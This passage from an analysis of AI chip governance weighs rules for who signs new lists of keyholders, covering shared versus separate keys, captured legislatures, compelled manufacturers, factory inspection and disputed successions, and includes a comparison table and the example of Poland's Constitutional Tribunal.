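The old members must also delete their shares afterwards, and there is no reliable way to check that they have. Five former members who kept copies could still sign together years later, because the key is the same and the chips still accept it. By contrast, a keyholder with a separate key loses her power over a chip as soon as the chip installs a list without her.

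Incumbents could also sabotage a handover by passing on shares of a different number, leaving the new group with a useless key. *Pivot* (2026) describes a similar handover for servers that share a secret, in which each old server must prove that what it passes on comes from its real share. Such a proof protects the key but does not show that the old group is handing it to the right people.

The main weakness of a shared key as a way to protect the choice of keyholders is that shareholders can pass it to a new group without changing the public key. In both protocols, the new group can have a different size and threshold. Any five shareholders in a 5-of-9 scheme could therefore pass the key to three friends under a 2-of-3 rule, and the chips would accept the friends' signatures. Maram and colleagues call the choice of the new group "out-of-scope", which is fair for a paper on cryptography.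 With separate keys, changing the keyholders at least requires a new list that anyone can inspect.

### Who should sign a new list

With separate keys, the designers can choose who must sign a new list. This could be the manufacturer alone, the sitting keyholders, or both together with an outside body that has no vote on training runs, such as a court or an international organisation. The table compares these rules in the nine-member scheme, where the keyholders' approval requires seven signatures.

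| Threat | Manufacturer signs | Keyholders sign | Both sign, with an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured legislature | Can replace everyone at once if the manufacturer complies | Three keyholders can refuse its candidates | Three keyholders, the manufacturer or the outside body can refuse |
| Self-serving incumbents | Manufacturer can remove them | Seven can pick every successor | Can block successors but not impose them |
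| Three keys lost | Manufacturer signs a new list | Nobody can change the list | Nobody can change the list without a recovery rule |
| State that can compel the manufacturer | Can write the list alone | Cannot change the list on existing chips | Can block new lists but not impose one on existing chips |

A captured legislature would start by changing who selects the keyholders. A manufacturer in the same country would have little reason to resist, since it would be following the new law. The keyholders could refuse to add the new appointees, but not for long if departing keyholders stop signing, because the list could no longer be changed after the third vacancy and the chips would stop working after the fifth.

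Keyholders who refuse are also overruling an elected parliament, and they may be wrong to do so. An outside body makes it harder for either side to win alone. It is most useful if parliament cannot appoint the body's members or cut off its funding.

Keyholders should not control the list alone, because they could use that control to serve themselves. Seven of the nine, if they agreed, could drop the other two at once and choose allies for every later vacancy. Three could more easily do harm by refusing every successor who might disagree with them. Sharing control with the manufacturer and an outside body prevents seven keyholders from taking over, but three could still refuse successors.

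If several keys are lost in a fire or an attack, relying on the manufacturer's signature is by far the simplest rule. The other rules need a recovery procedure, which could let the manufacturer, the outside body and five keyholders sign a new list if three months pass without seven keyholders signing one. But a chip can't distinguish a lost key from a refusal to sign, so this procedure would also let five keyholders override three who were deliberately refusing. That may be acceptable, since the five would still need the other two signatures and the three would have time to object publicly.

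The last test is the hardest. If the manufacturer alone signs firmware updates, a government that can secretly order it to sign one controls every chip that installs that update. The keyholders' signatures protect existing chips only if all firmware needs them. Otherwise, the manufacturer can update the rest of the firmware by itself and remove the program that counts the signatures, without changing the list of keyholders.

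Even then, a government could compel the manufacturer to put a different list into new chips at the factory. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced work about 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. A government that controlled the factory's list could therefore leave existing chips unaltered and wait for them to become outdated, as other governments have waited for judges to retire. It could gain control of most leading-edge compute this way in roughly four years.

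None of the three rules prevents this, because there is no earlier list to check the first one against. Somebody other than the manufacturer has to inspect what the factory installs. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body oversee production and test a random sample of finished devices. In their example, inspectors who test one device in 1,000 have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. They would be far more likely to catch a government that changed the list in every new chip.

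Requiring all three signatures is the best protection against a takeover, provided there is a recovery rule and outsiders inspect new chips. But an honest replacement is also most likely to fail under this rule, since any signer can hold it up. The old list would usually stay in force in the meantime, so incumbents would gain from delay. As with separate selectors, extra signatures make little difference if one government controls all the signers.

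### Two successors for one seat

A valid signature does not prove that the signer holds office lawfully or signed freely. Usually nobody disputes the signer's right to the office, but somebody would when governments fight over the selection of keyholders.

In Poland, two successive parliaments elected different judges to the same seats on the Constitutional Tribunal. Suppose two selecting bodies do the same with a keyholder's seat, one set up under the old law and the other under a new law that the first considers unconstitutional. Each names a successor who has a working key, and each publishes a new list of nine keyholders. The two lists have eight names in common.

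If neither list gets seven signatures, the chips keep the old list. If one does, the chips accept it, whether or not a court would agree. The sitting keyholders therefore decide which selecting body is lawful, although nobody appointed them to settle constitutional disputes.

Both lists could also pass. With nine keyholders and seven signatures required, at least five keyholders would have to sign both (7 + 7 − 9 = 5). If the rule required only five signatures, one keyholder signing both would be enough. If both lists passed, chips in different data centres would have different keyholders. If the lists also had the same version number, rollback protection could stop a chip from switching to the other list.

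The drafters could name a court in advance and require its signature on any disputed list of keyholders. This works only while both sides accept the court's rulings. In Poland, each side at some point rejected rulings of the Constitutional Tribunal. A chip can check that a signature comes from the court's key, but not whether the people using the key are the court's lawful judges.

The same problem arises if the keyholders are states. After a coup, the new rulers may hold the key while the old government keeps its seat in international bodies. If a country breaks up, two governments may claim one key. The other keyholders can sign a list that recognises one claimant, but that is a diplomatic decision, and states often disagree about such decisions for years.

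Engineers can give people more time to settle a dispute by making a new list of keyholders take effect only 60 days after its signers publish it. The old keyholders could go on renewing licences until then, and courts, parliaments and other states could object before control of any chip changed. But somebody would still have to decide whether an objection was valid, and the keyholders would have to be willing to follow that decision.
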